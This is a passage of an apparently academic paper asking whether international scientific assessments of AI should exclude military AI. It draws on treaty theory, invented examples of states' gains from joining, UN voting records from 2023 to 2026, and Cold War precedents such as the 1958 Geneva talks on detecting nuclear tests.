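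In their conclusion, Vaynman and Volpe similarly expect efforts to control military AI to face insurmountable challenges. That forecast goes beyond their data. They excluded technologies that only enhance other weapons, reasoning that states have little to gain from limiting them, and AI is often such a technology. The forecast also does not apply to all military AI. A narrow program that steers one type of missile has few uses, and inspectors might recognise it if they had access to the code.

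The two variables lead to different predictions when applied to an assessment instead of a treaty. Low distinguishability weakens the information claim, because if an army's model is nearly the same as a commercial one, a civilian report on the commercial model's abilities and faults already describes much of what the army has. Low distinguishability also makes a military exclusion harder to apply, as the UN Panel found with biological weapons.

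High integration supports the participation claim. A chapter on how an army uses language models for logistics could reveal something about its ammunition, fuel and plans, because the same software may handle all three. Companies may object as well as militaries. Vaynman and Volpe note that during negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, industry pressed for limits on inspections to protect its trade secrets. AI developers that sell to both civilian and military customers would have a similar interest.

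For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments might do better to regulate behaviour than possession, since others can observe the effects of an action without entering a laboratory. However, governments can then respond only after the damage is done. Focusing on behaviour suits scientists fairly well, because a panel could review published evidence about what happened when armies used AI in a particular war and leave aside what those armies still have in development.

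### Depth against participation

The participation claim is part of an old argument about whether international agreements must ask less of states to attract more of them. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the sceptical case in 1996. Other scholars had concluded that enforcement mattered little because states usually obey the treaties they sign. Downs and his colleagues replied that many treaties ask governments to do only slightly more than they would have done anyway. They called an agreement deep if it required a large departure from what states would otherwise do, and argued that deep agreements need enforcement.

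They wrote about obedience, but the same reasoning applies to membership. If a hundred governments support an assessment that covers nothing they care about, their support is weak evidence of its worth. By this reasoning, a civilian-only report might attract wide support because it is shallow.

Michael Gilligan questioned in 2004 whether agreements must trade breadth for depth. He traced the supposed trade-off to an assumption that all members must adopt the same level of policy, so that each reluctant newcomer lowers the common level. The trade-off disappears if each member can have its own level, because an agreement can then admit reluctant states without weakening what the enthusiastic ones do.

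Gilligan's solution works for what governments contribute to an assessment, but much less well for what experts publish about them. States could contribute different amounts of evidence, or some of them could sponsor a separate military annex. However, every reader sees the same published chapter, and a state that declined to sponsor the annex might still find its army described in it.

Thomas Bernauer and colleagues tested the trade-off between depth and participation in 2013 on more than 200 global environmental treaties. They divided depth into separate treaty features and estimated how each affected the number of countries that took part. Treaties with more specific obligations attracted fewer countries. Monitoring and enforcement provisions had no such effect, while offers of assistance and procedures for settling disputes were associated with wider participation.

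So the content of an agreement can put states off, but less uniformly than the general claim about depth suggests. For AI, this result is indirect evidence at best, because monitoring a river does not help anyone attack a military base, and an assessment imposes no obligations, specific or vague. The sample is also biased by selection. It contains only treaties that states concluded, and negotiators had presumably removed some of the clauses that would have driven governments away.

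### A constructed example of joining

A state joins if it expects to gain more than it loses by taking part. The invented numbers below show how the participation claim can hold or fail.

Suppose two rivals, A and B, are deciding whether to join an assessment that covers civilian and military AI. Each would gain 4 from taking part, but A would lose 3 and B would lose 6 from the exposure of military information, perhaps because B has a weakness to hide. On balance, A gains 1 by joining, while B would lose 2 and stays out.

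If the organisers drop military AI, exposure falls to zero, but part of the benefit is lost too. Both join as long as any benefit remains. This example assumes that the narrower assessment is worth 2 to each.

| Assessment | A's net gain from joining | B's net gain from joining | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, worth 4 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 − 6 = −2 | A only |
| Narrow, worth 2 | 2 | 2 | Both |
| Wide, worth 7 | 7 − 3 = 4 | 7 − 6 = 1 | Both |

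In the last row the wide assessment is worth 7, perhaps because both states have begun to fear an accident with military AI. Both would now join it despite the exposure, so leaving out military AI was unnecessary. The omission also lowers their combined gain from 5 with the wide assessment to 4 with the narrow one.

B would still prefer the narrow version in that case, since it gains 2 from it and only 1 from the wide one. It would therefore argue for the exclusion in negotiations, and might well threaten to stay away. Fearon's problem arises again here, because B loses nothing by making a threat and has the same reason to make it whether or not it means it. A threat recorded during drafting would thus be weaker evidence for the participation claim than it first appears, and weaker than an actual absence.

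The example also assumes that a state can avoid exposure by staying out. That is true if the body collects secrets from its members, but largely false if it relies on published work, because its experts can write about B's army whether or not B sends anyone. If B loses the 6 either way, it ends up at −2 by joining and −6 by staying away, so it joins. If this reasoning is right, most states worried about exposure will argue about the mandate beforehand and then attend rather than boycott.

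Much of the benefit of 4 likewise goes to states that stay out, because anyone can read the Safety Report without having nominated an adviser. The remaining reasons to join are a say over the draft, an early look at it and some standing with other governments. These may be worth little, and if so, even a small drawback could keep a state away. Membership is therefore an uncertain guide to what a state thinks of the report's contents.

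### A constructed example of learning from civilian findings

How much a rival loses when a report omits military AI depends on how much the rival can infer from the civilian part. Suppose that countries' levels of civilian and military AI capability are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and the two are linearly related. Their correlation is r, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that one level determines the other exactly. These numbers are again invented.

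If state A's estimate of B's military level has a standard deviation of 10 before A reads any assessment, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the true level lies within 10 points of A's best guess. Once A learns B's exact civilian level from a perfect civilian assessment, the standard deviation of its military estimate is 10 × √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between B's civilian and military levels.

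| Correlation r | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 8.7 |
| 0.2 | 9.8 |

The civilian report is very useful when the correlation (r) between civilian and military AI is 0.9 and nearly useless when it is 0.2. At 0.5, which many people would call a fair correlation, the report removes only about 13% of the uncertainty. Halving the uncertainty requires an r of about 0.87. Critics of the information claim therefore have to show that civilian and military AI are closely related, not just that they are related.

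The table's figures also understate the remaining uncertainty, because they hold only if the report measures civilian capability without error. If half the variation in the published measure is noise, a true correlation of 0.9 leaves a standard deviation of 7.7 instead of 4.4.

Several things would raise r. Armies may buy the same models as companies, run them on the same chips and hire the same engineers. Models that anyone can download further narrow the gap between military and civilian capability. Other things would lower r. An army may train its models on secret data, take years to buy software that a bank could install in a month, or fail to teach its officers how to use it. If a government moved its best researchers into a secret laboratory, civilian capability could fall as military capability rose. A rival that expected the two to move together would then wrongly conclude that military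 capability had fallen.

r may not have a single value, because "military capability" covers several things. The correlation is probably high for what a model can do in a test, such as finding a flaw in a program, and probably much lower for what an army does with the model, such as how long an officer spends checking a suggested target. Vaynman and Volpe's low distinguishability applies mainly to the underlying model and is weak evidence of how people use it. None of these theories provides a measured value for either correlation.

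States can also tamper with the civilian signal once they know that rivals rely on it. To look weak, a government could ask its companies to delay a release or withhold their best test results. To look strong, it could publicise a demonstration that works only under ideal conditions. The correlation that held before rivals relied on it would then mislead them. But a company that hides its best model loses customers, and one that exaggerates will disappoint them. By Fearon's reasoning, this makes commercial performance more believable than a ministry's announcement, at least where customers can test the product.

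### What would show each claim false

The participation claim is wrong if rival states would join whether or not the assessment covered military AI. The 2027 review could test this. If the General Assembly dropped the exclusion and no rival power then withdrew or obstructed the work, that would be strong evidence against the claim. The theory also implies that states with more to lose from exposure should press harder for exclusion. If small countries with no military AI pressed as hard as large ones, some other motive would have to explain it, such as habit or a wish to protect other forums.

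If governments that object to a military chapter did not object to independent institutes publishing the same facts, that would also count against the claim, even if no one joined or left. Exposure could not then be what worried them. They might instead object to the authority that a United Nations panel would give those facts.

The information claim would be false if civilian findings closely predicted military ones. Researchers could check this when a government declassifies an old programme, by comparing the capabilities it had with what outsiders would have estimated from the country's companies and universities at the time. If the estimates were consistently close, that would mean r is high and rivals lose little from the omission. The claim would also fail if knowing more about a rival's systems did not make governments less afraid of how the rival would use them.

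## Which states joined, and how they voted, with military AI in or out

Since 2023 the General Assembly has voted repeatedly on military AI and has also passed texts on civilian AI that expressly leave out armed forces, so the same governments have had to take a position on both. If the participation claim is right, rival powers should accept the civilian texts and resist the military ones. Russia has roughly followed that pattern, but China has gone along with most texts of both kinds, and the United States supported both in 2024 and now opposes both.

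UN press officers usually list the states that voted against a text or abstained, but not those that voted for it. In the table, "probably for" means that a state is on neither list, though it may have been absent. "Not against" means that a state is not on the list of opponents and no list of abstainers is available.

| | United States | China | Russia | Israel | United Kingdom | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
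| **Civilian AI only** | | | | | | |
| General resolution on AI, March 2024 | No vote held (proposed the text) | No vote held | No vote held | No vote held | No vote held | No vote held |
| Terms of the UN Panel, August 2025 | No vote held | No vote held | No vote held | No vote held | No vote held | No vote held |
| Members of the UN Panel, February 2026 | Against | For | For | Probably for | Probably for | Abstained |
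| **Military AI** | | | | | | |
| Autonomous weapons, November 2023 (committee) | Probably for | Abstained | Against | Abstained | Probably for | Probably for |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against | Against | Probably for | Probably for |
| Military AI in general, December 2025 | Against | Probably for | Against | Against | For (co-sponsor) | For (co-sponsor) |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Against | Not against | Against | Against | Against | Not against |
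| Autonomous weapons, October 2026 (committee) | Against | Not against | Against | Against | Not against | Not against |

### Civilian texts

The Assembly adopted the American resolution of March 2024 without a vote. Global Issues reported in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) that the resolution called on states, among other things, to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human-rights law. The American government at the time was therefore content for the UN to advise on civilian AI.

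The next US administration also let the UN Panel's terms pass without a vote, in August 2025, though it was willing to object to other texts. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the United States demanded a vote that same morning on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. It lost 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions.

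The military exclusion may have secured American consent to the Panel, since the United States was willing to stand alone over a routine text but let the Panel pass. That consent lasted about four weeks, though the exclusion clause did not change. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that at a Security Council debate on 24 September, the United States rejected the Global Dialogue, which the Assembly had created in the same resolution as the Panel. The next day, it stayed away from the Dialogue's launch.

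When the Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* lists 117 votes in favour, 2 against (the United States and Paraguay) and 2 abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 member states did not vote.

The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, she also said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that the selection of the members had not been transparent. None of these objections concerns military secrets, and narrowing what the Panel may study will not persuade a government that believes the UN should not be involved in AI.

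She also told the UN to return to its core missions, and the first she named was international peace and security, the part of the subject the Assembly had barred the Panel from studying. Even so, the United States apparently does not welcome UN work on military AI. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*, on a later debate in the First Committee (the Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security), reports the American view that the UN is the wrong place to discuss superintelligence in the military domain.

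In the February speech, the representative also described AI as one of the technologies that will determine "economic and strategic competition" in this century, and that view may explain more. A government that regards ordinary commercial AI as a strategic asset gets little reassurance from a clause about the military domain, because much of what it wants to protect is civilian.

Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado, are on the Panel even though the United States voted against it. Other members include Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Scientists can therefore help write the reports even when their government opposes the Panel, so a government's absence may matter less than the participation claim assumes.

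Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because it objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, over what it described as his close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Its objection was not about scope either, though a country at war may see military significance in who sits on a civilian body.

China nominated experts to the Safety Report's advisory panel in both 2025 and 2026. The United States did so in 2025 but is missing from the 2026 list, as is Russia. Neither edition had a chapter on armed forces, so the treatment of military AI cannot explain the American absence in 2026. The change of administration is the obvious candidate, though the list doesn't include reasons.

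Russia's absence is even harder to interpret. Bruun and colleagues note that Russia was not invited to the February 2025 Paris summit, one of the series behind the Safety Report. Its absence can therefore hardly be read as a choice to stay away.

At the Paris summit, 62 states signed a declaration on sustainable and inclusive AI. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The British government's reasons included concerns about national security and global governance, even though the declaration left out weapons and dealt with matters such as access to AI, jobs and energy use. Some commentators thought Britain's real motive was to stay close to Washington.

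The most revealing vote on civilian AI came in November 2026, on a Russian draft in the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters. The draft would affirm the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI for development, and it addresses support for the Panel and the Dialogue. *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), from the Russian technology site CNews, gives the same vote but 42 abstentions.

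Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft. Its opponents included Japan, Switzerland and Norway, which seldom object to UN work on AI. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the sponsors were trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before its substantive discussions had started. Canada said its objections were mainly procedural. A Russian diplomat said Western states opposed the draft because of its language on sharing technology and preventing monopolies. None of the objections in these accounts concerned armed forces, which the draft expressly excluded.

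### Military texts

The Assembly has voted on lethal autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records the first committee vote as 164 states in favour, 5 against and 8 abstaining. In December 2025, the full Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour and 5 against, according to Hürriyet Daily News in *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

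Support has hardly changed, but some of the states opposing the text have. Russia and Belarus voted against it all three times. India, Mali and Niger voted against it in 2023, but by 2025 they had stopped, and the United States, Israel and North Korea had started.

The United States had voted for the autonomous-weapons resolution in 2024, and Israel had abstained. Bruun and colleagues think the change of American administration, rising geopolitical tension and each country's objections to the wording probably explain much of the shift. American armed forces had roughly the same secrets to protect in 2024 as in 2025, so an unchanged fear of exposing them cannot explain the American reversal.

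The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored a separate resolution on military AI other than autonomous weapons. The Assembly adopted it in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against. China very likely voted in favour, since it is not listed among the opponents or abstainers and only 16 members cast no vote.

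This is the best available evidence on China, because the resolution covers military AI in general and comes from two American allies. If China accepted only discussions that leave out its armed forces, it could have opposed this resolution or abstained, but it did neither. It did abstain on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2025, which suggests that it is more cautious about texts that could lead to rules for particular weapons.

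Britain and France showed the same caution in their votes on nuclear weapons. On the day they supported the general resolution on military AI, which both had co-sponsored, they voted against a resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. In it, the Assembly demanded that states keep human control and oversight over these systems. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea also voted against it, so six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons or, in Israel's case, are widely believed to.

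Britain and France may well accept the principle of human control but object to the Assembly making demands about their arsenals. Their split vote at least suggests that "military AI" is too broad a category for predicting what a state will refuse. A government can support talks on the subject but resist a text that comes close to the weapons it most depends on.

A text does not lose support simply because it deals with military matters. Of the states that voted or abstained on each, 94% favoured the general resolution on military AI, 97% favoured the UN Panel's members, and 43% favoured Russia's draft on civilian AI. Most of these states have little military AI to expose, so the percentages reflect the position of the Assembly as a whole more than that of the few powers whose participation is in question.

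### What the military forums produce

One reason the Safety Report gave in 2024 and 2025 for leaving out military AI was that other forums covered such topics. Several forums do discuss military AI, but they don't produce scientific assessments.

The oldest discussion takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty restricting weapons such as mines and incendiary devices. A group of governmental experts has led the work on lethal autonomous weapons since 2017. Despite its name, the group consists of state delegations. Since 2023, its task has been to draft, by consensus, the elements of a possible agreement. Its main product is a "rolling text", which the Dutch chair revises after each round of talks.

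The United States, China, Russia and Israel all take part in the talks. This complicates the participation claim, because rivals have been discussing a military use of AI together for years. But the talks run by consensus, so attending carries little risk. A government that attends can block a sentence it dislikes, and it would lose that power by staying away.

The delegations also use the talks to limit what the group may cover. According to Bruun and colleagues, most states wanted to drop the word "lethal" from the description of the weapons, so that it would also cover weapons that injure people or damage property. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the description to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage a target. Other states thought this too narrow, because selection already includes identification.

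The outcome of these technical-sounding arguments over definitions decides which of a country's weapons a future agreement would cover. Bruun and colleagues trace the disagreement to states' interests in a broad or narrow scope. A scientific panel could define the same weapons by how they work, but if states had to approve its definitions, they would probably disagree again for the same reasons.

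In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to an AFP report in Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

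The treaty's review conference took up the text in November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. Africanews reports in *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) that around 100 countries agreed that regulation was needed, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. The conference settled on two more years to "elaborate" a possible agreement. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed only to talk for a fourteenth year.

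The expert group may now develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026). Procedural disputes kept the conference from reviewing how states carry out the existing treaty, which was the agenda item closest to fact-finding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the missed review very unfortunate.

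In May 2025, 96 states attended two days of consultations in New York on autonomous weapons. The following month, the UN Secretary-General published a report on other military uses of AI, which is the closest thing the UN has to a common account of the subject. At the General Assembly's request, he had asked governments and others for their views, and the report summarises their replies. States listed faster decisions, better logistics and stronger cyber defence among the benefits. Their concerns included having too little time to check a target, losing human control, and unintended escalation.

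A summary of governments' opinions is useful, but it is a poor substitute for an assessment. If ten states write that AI makes targeting more accurate, the Secretary-General can report that they believe it, but he has no mandate to check the claim against experiments or battlefield records. States also lose nothing by making such claims in their replies, so by Fearon's reasoning their rivals should discount them.

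The Secretary-General received 49 submissions, only 31 of them from member states, whereas 73 states had responded to a similar request on autonomous weapons in 2024. Bruun and colleagues suggest that governments have better-developed positions on autonomous weapons, or more capacity to address them. The report led the Assembly to schedule three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, where states could discuss its conclusions. Britain also convened a Security Council debate on AI and security in 2023, as did the United States in 2024 and South Korea in 2025. The South Korean debate was not intended to produce a decision.

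Outside the UN, the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China endorsed a short call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a longer blueprint, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration, but the United States and China did not. The next summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027.

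These summits covered military AI from the start, so a switch from civilian to military subjects cannot explain why China, and later the United States, stopped endorsing the resulting documents. China stopped after the documents became more detailed, and the United States stopped after its government changed. Both had earlier endorsed a general statement about responsible military use, which a state can sign without describing any weapons.

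The 2023 summit also set up the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an independent body whose September 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, is the closest existing equivalent to a scientific assessment of military AI. The summit asked the commission for strategic guidance, with short-term and long-term recommendations for governments and others, so its report is prescriptive, unlike the Safety Report and the UN Panel's reports. The commission also has a narrower sponsor than the Panel.

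The claim that other forums cover military AI is true of rules but less true of scientific evidence. Diplomats have spent more than a decade discussing how to define autonomous weapons and what the law requires of those who use them. None of these forums issues a regular scientific assessment of how military AI performs. A government that wanted one would have to commission it domestically.

### How much the votes can prove

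The United States voted against the members of a panel whose mandate already excluded military AI, so that exclusion is not enough to keep a major power in. The participation claim still holds in a weaker form, in which the exclusion is necessary but other things can drive a state away. In terms of the joining condition, leaving out armed forces removes a government's concern about military exposure, but the government may still object to recognising the panel's authority.

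Evidence that military AI has to be excluded would have to come from states that accept civilian bodies but refuse military ones. Russia is the clearest example. It voted for the UN Panel's members and introduced its own draft on civilian AI, but has voted against the texts on military AI, autonomous weapons and nuclear command. North Korea and Belarus co-sponsored Russia's draft a month after voting against the resolution on autonomous weapons.

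Israel is perhaps a better test, because it often votes with the United States. In December 2025 both countries voted against all three military texts. Two months later the United States opposed the UN Panel's members, but Israel joined an EU-led statement welcoming the Panel. The difference in subject is a plausible reason why the two countries differed on the Panel, although Israel may simply have seen less at stake in a panel of academics.

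All these comparisons are complicated by the fact that the UN Panel is not allowed even to make recommendations, while the talks on autonomous weapons could end in a treaty. A state that dislikes binding rules might therefore accept the Panel and oppose the weapons texts, even if it has no objection to scientists describing its military use of AI. In 2023 Russia said it voted against the autonomous-weapons resolution because the text would undermine the existing expert group. That is an objection to moving the talks from the group, which works by consensus, to the General Assembly, where the majority decides.

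Russia voted against the general resolution on military AI, even though the resolution's main decision was to hold informal exchanges. Dislike of binding rules therefore does not fully explain its vote, unless Russia expected the talks to lead to rules later. It had some reason to expect this, since the Secretary-General had just recommended a dedicated UN process on military AI.

Who sponsors a resolution influences the vote at least as much as what it covers. The American text of March 2024 and the Russian draft of November 2026 both dealt with civilian AI and development and left out armed forces. The American text passed without a vote, while 57 states voted against the Russian one. Their contents differed, and the UN had created its own AI bodies in the meantime, but Western governments would probably have treated the Russian draft differently if Costa Rica had introduced it.

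China is the main reason to doubt that scientific assessments need to exclude military AI. It joined the civilian assessments, takes part in the talks on autonomous weapons and apparently voted for the general resolution on military AI. Its record suggests that it attends, argues for a narrow scope and declines to sign what it finds too specific. If it treated a scientific assessment the same way, it would probably object to a draft chapter on military uses but leave its experts on the panel. This is a guess based on negotiations in which China could block results it didn't want, a power it would not have over an independent panel.

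Voting for a resolution also requires little of a state. The 167 states that supported the general resolution on military AI promised no information about their armed forces. When the Secretary-General asked states only for their views on the subject, 31 replied. An assessment that needed data from defence ministries would presumably get even fewer replies. The Assembly has not yet voted on any scientific assessment of military AI, so the record shows how states respond to proposals for talks and rules, but not how they would respond to a scientific assessment.

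## Earlier scientific assessments that faced military secrecy

Military secrecy has long been a problem for international science. Since 1955, governments have had experts assess at least five subjects on which armed forces held much of the evidence or had a strong interest in the findings.

| Assessment | Did rivals take part? | Military matter covered | What states disclosed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
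| UN radiation committee, from 1955 | Yes, both superpowers | Fallout from bomb tests, but not the bombs | Measurements of radioactivity | Reports in 1958 and 1962, then a partial test ban in 1963 |
| Nuclear test detection, 1958 to 1996 | Yes, both superpowers | How to detect tests, but not whether to ban them | Recordings of tests and earthquakes | Agreement in 1958, a dispute in 1959, a full test-ban treaty in 1996 |
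| Ozone assessments, from the late 1980s | Yes | Military use of halon fire extinguishers | In broad terms, which equipment relied on halons | An end to new production, with continued use of old stocks |
| Climate reporting, from the 1990s | Yes | Military fuel use, incompletely | Partial totals | A lasting gap in the data |
| UN panel on the effects of nuclear war, from 2024 | Some nuclear-armed states opposed it | Effects of nuclear war, but not weapon designs | Little secret data needed | Too new to judge |

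### Fallout without the bombs

In the early 1950s, open-air hydrogen-bomb tests spread radioactive dust around the world, including over countries that had no bombs. In 1955 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 913 (X), *Effects of atomic radiation*, without a vote, setting up a scientific committee to study the danger. The committee included scientists from 15 countries, among them the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, then the only three with nuclear weapons.

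The committee studied radiation from every source, including rocks, X-rays, industry and bombs. It assessed how much radiation people received and what harm it did, but did not examine weapon design.

Governments also tried to control where the evidence came from. The UN General Assembly's record of the founding debate shows one delegate complaining that the draft would stop members from looking at information from anyone except member states. The restriction may have mattered less in practice. In August 1958 the N.Z. Press Association reported in *Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health* that the committee had spent two years on data from governments and private bodies. American officials said their government had handed over its fallout studies without reserve, including analyses of soil, plants and food.

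These measurements had military origins. Herran (2013), in *From unscare to UNSCEAR*, traces the monitoring networks to the late 1940s, when the superpowers built them to watch each other. Doctors can use radioactive debris to work out how much radiation people have absorbed, and intelligence officers can use it to work out what kind of bomb went off. But wind carries debris across borders, so a rival could collect its own, and sharing the figures revealed less than it might seem.

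The Soviet Union wanted the report to call for an immediate end to nuclear tests, but the committee's member countries rejected this by 10 votes to 3, with 2 abstentions. India proposed that the report state that tests were currently the main source of the rise in worldwide contamination. This also failed, with five countries in favour, five against and five abstaining. The United States voted for the Indian text, Britain voted against it and the Soviet Union abstained, so the members did not simply divide into Cold War blocs.

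The final wording came close to what the Soviet Union had asked for. The committee wrote that ending contamination from nuclear explosions would benefit human health, but added that decisions on how to control radiation were outside its work. All the members approved the report. The two superpowers could accept this awkward finding about a military activity, presumably because the committee did not tell them what to do. According to the UN General Assembly's record of the debate later that year, the sponsors of a follow-up resolution saw no need to restate the committee's terms.

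UNIS Vienna (2006), the UN's information service in Vienna, marked the committee's fiftieth anniversary by crediting its 1958 and 1962 reports with laying the scientific grounds for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The treaty also had other causes. Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, writes that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 moved both sides to make a serious effort after years of fruitless talks.

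The committee's narrow scope left out little that its readers needed. A government deciding whether to stop atmospheric tests needed to know what fallout did to people, and it could learn that without knowing how any country's bombs worked.

### The Geneva scientists and a military question

The strongest evidence against the participation claim comes from the same years. In July 1958, American and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to study how one country could detect another's secret nuclear weapons tests.

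Both governments had suggested a test ban the year before, but disagreed about where to begin. President Eisenhower wanted scientists to design a monitoring system before any political talks. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first rejected this as a delaying tactic, then agreed.

In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, written for CIA readers and later released by the agency, Scoville describes how the conference nearly failed over its scope. For two days the Soviet delegation pressed the West to promise that testing would stop if the scientists succeeded, while the Western delegation insisted on a purely technical agenda. The Soviets then asked for a day's delay, evidently to consult Moscow, and gave in.

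A narrow scope therefore did help keep both sides in the talks, but the delegations left out the political decision and still covered the military subject.

The Americans disclosed mostly measurements, while the Soviets presented theory. When the Soviet delegation offered optimistic calculations of how far away microphones could detect an explosion, three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 observations of real tests and found that the ranges would be much shorter. The Soviets accepted the Western text almost unchanged. Data from Rainier, an American underground test of September 1957, also persuaded the Soviets that explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes.

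In one disclosure, an American scientist reported that his colleagues had blocked the radio signal from a shallow underground explosion. When the Soviets questioned him, he admitted that the bomb had been under 75 feet of earth. The Soviets found this very funny and never fully accepted the better evidence that the Americans produced later.

On other points the Soviets seemed to fear spying. They resisted using aircraft to collect radioactive debris, which held up agreement for several weeks, until they accepted that each country's own aircraft could fly over its territory with foreign observers on board. A Western proposal to use radio equipment to detect explosions at very high altitudes led to a Saturday meeting that lasted more than ten hours and ended without agreement. The West dropped the proposal the following week.

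The largest question was how many monitoring posts were needed. To detect explosions as small as one kiloton (equivalent to a thousand tons of TNT), the West first wanted about 650 posts worldwide and the Soviets 100. For a threshold of five kilotons, the West lowered its figure to 160 to 170, and the Soviets raised theirs from 130 to match. In doing so, the Soviets agreed to 15 to 20 posts on their own soil, each with a staff of at least 30. Even this network would have left 20 to 100 suspicious tremors a year that only on-site inspectors could explain.

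The talks also changed what the Americans believed about Soviet intentions. Many in the US delegation had arrived expecting the Soviets to design a system they could cheat. Instead, the Soviets pressed for greater sensitivity than the West proposed and made concessions on foreign staff and inspection. Scoville concluded that if the Soviets wanted to test again, they would openly abandon an agreement rather than risk being caught violating it. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 after a pause, it announced the decision beforehand.

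The Americans learned this private information by watching what the other side would concede in negotiations. A panel of independent scientists reading journals would not learn it, because governments do not negotiate on such a panel.

Both governments asked the Secretary-General to pass on the findings, which he circulated as the UN Security Council's *Rapport de la Conférence d'experts* (1958). Eisenhower then offered to negotiate on the basis of the report and to stop American tests for a year unless the Soviets resumed theirs.

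But disclosure may also have done damage. According to Time's *The Atom Nuclear Tests Stop*, the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had heard a theory from Western experts that the friendly talks in Geneva showed the Soviets how far behind they were in nuclear weapons, and that they then lost interest in a ban. This is weak evidence, because Dulles was passing on a guess about Soviet motives, but it is a plausible example of the trade-off between transparency and security.

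### Why more data brought less agreement

In 1958 the scientists had records from only one fully contained underground explosion. Over the following months the United States carried out more, and five of them produced strong seismic waves. When scientists from both countries met again in November 1959 to discuss the new recordings, they agreed on almost nothing.

Part of the dispute was about one formula. Seismologists needed to know how large an earthquake a bomb of a given size would resemble. If Y is the size of the explosion in kilotons and M the magnitude of the tremor, the Americans proposed

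M = 3.65 + log Y

The Soviets left out the smaller explosions, recalculated some of the magnitudes and proposed

M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The two formulas agree for a bomb of about 45 kilotons, but the difference between them grows as bombs get smaller. At one kiloton, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so this difference greatly changed how many earthquakes anyone looking for a secret test would have to distinguish from it. The 1958 conference had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton test. The Americans now put the number at 25,000, and the Soviets put it at 3,000.

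The scientists also argued over the American seismograph and over a theory that exploding a bomb in a large cavern would weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. If that was right, a country could hide an explosion 20 times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The American physicists Albert Latter, who opposed a test ban, and Hans Bethe, who favoured one, both defended the theory. Soviet scientists replied that a cavern would make no difference, or might even strengthen the signal.

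Barth read the verbatim records and found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. He found no order to the Americans to stress disagreement, and no sign that the Soviets disbelieved their own claims. In his view, the evidence was uncertain enough to support either reading, and each side chose the one that suited its government. The Soviet chairman, Yevgeny Fedorov, wanted a ban quickly and treated the 1958 report almost as a legal document. The Americans distrusted the Soviets and wanted a system that would catch violations.

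In 1963 diplomats agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where the scientists could not agree on how well monitoring would work.

The dispute gives reason to doubt that a shared assessment of military AI would settle arguments between rivals. Members of the UN Panel serve in a personal capacity, which removes one source of pressure but would not remove the distrust that shaped the American reading in 1959. Evidence about how AI performs in war is probably at least as open to interpretation as a seismogram. The AI assessments have one advantage over the 1958 report in that no treaty depends on the previous year's edition, so the experts can correct it without being accused of breaking a deal.

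### Twenty years of sharing earthquakes

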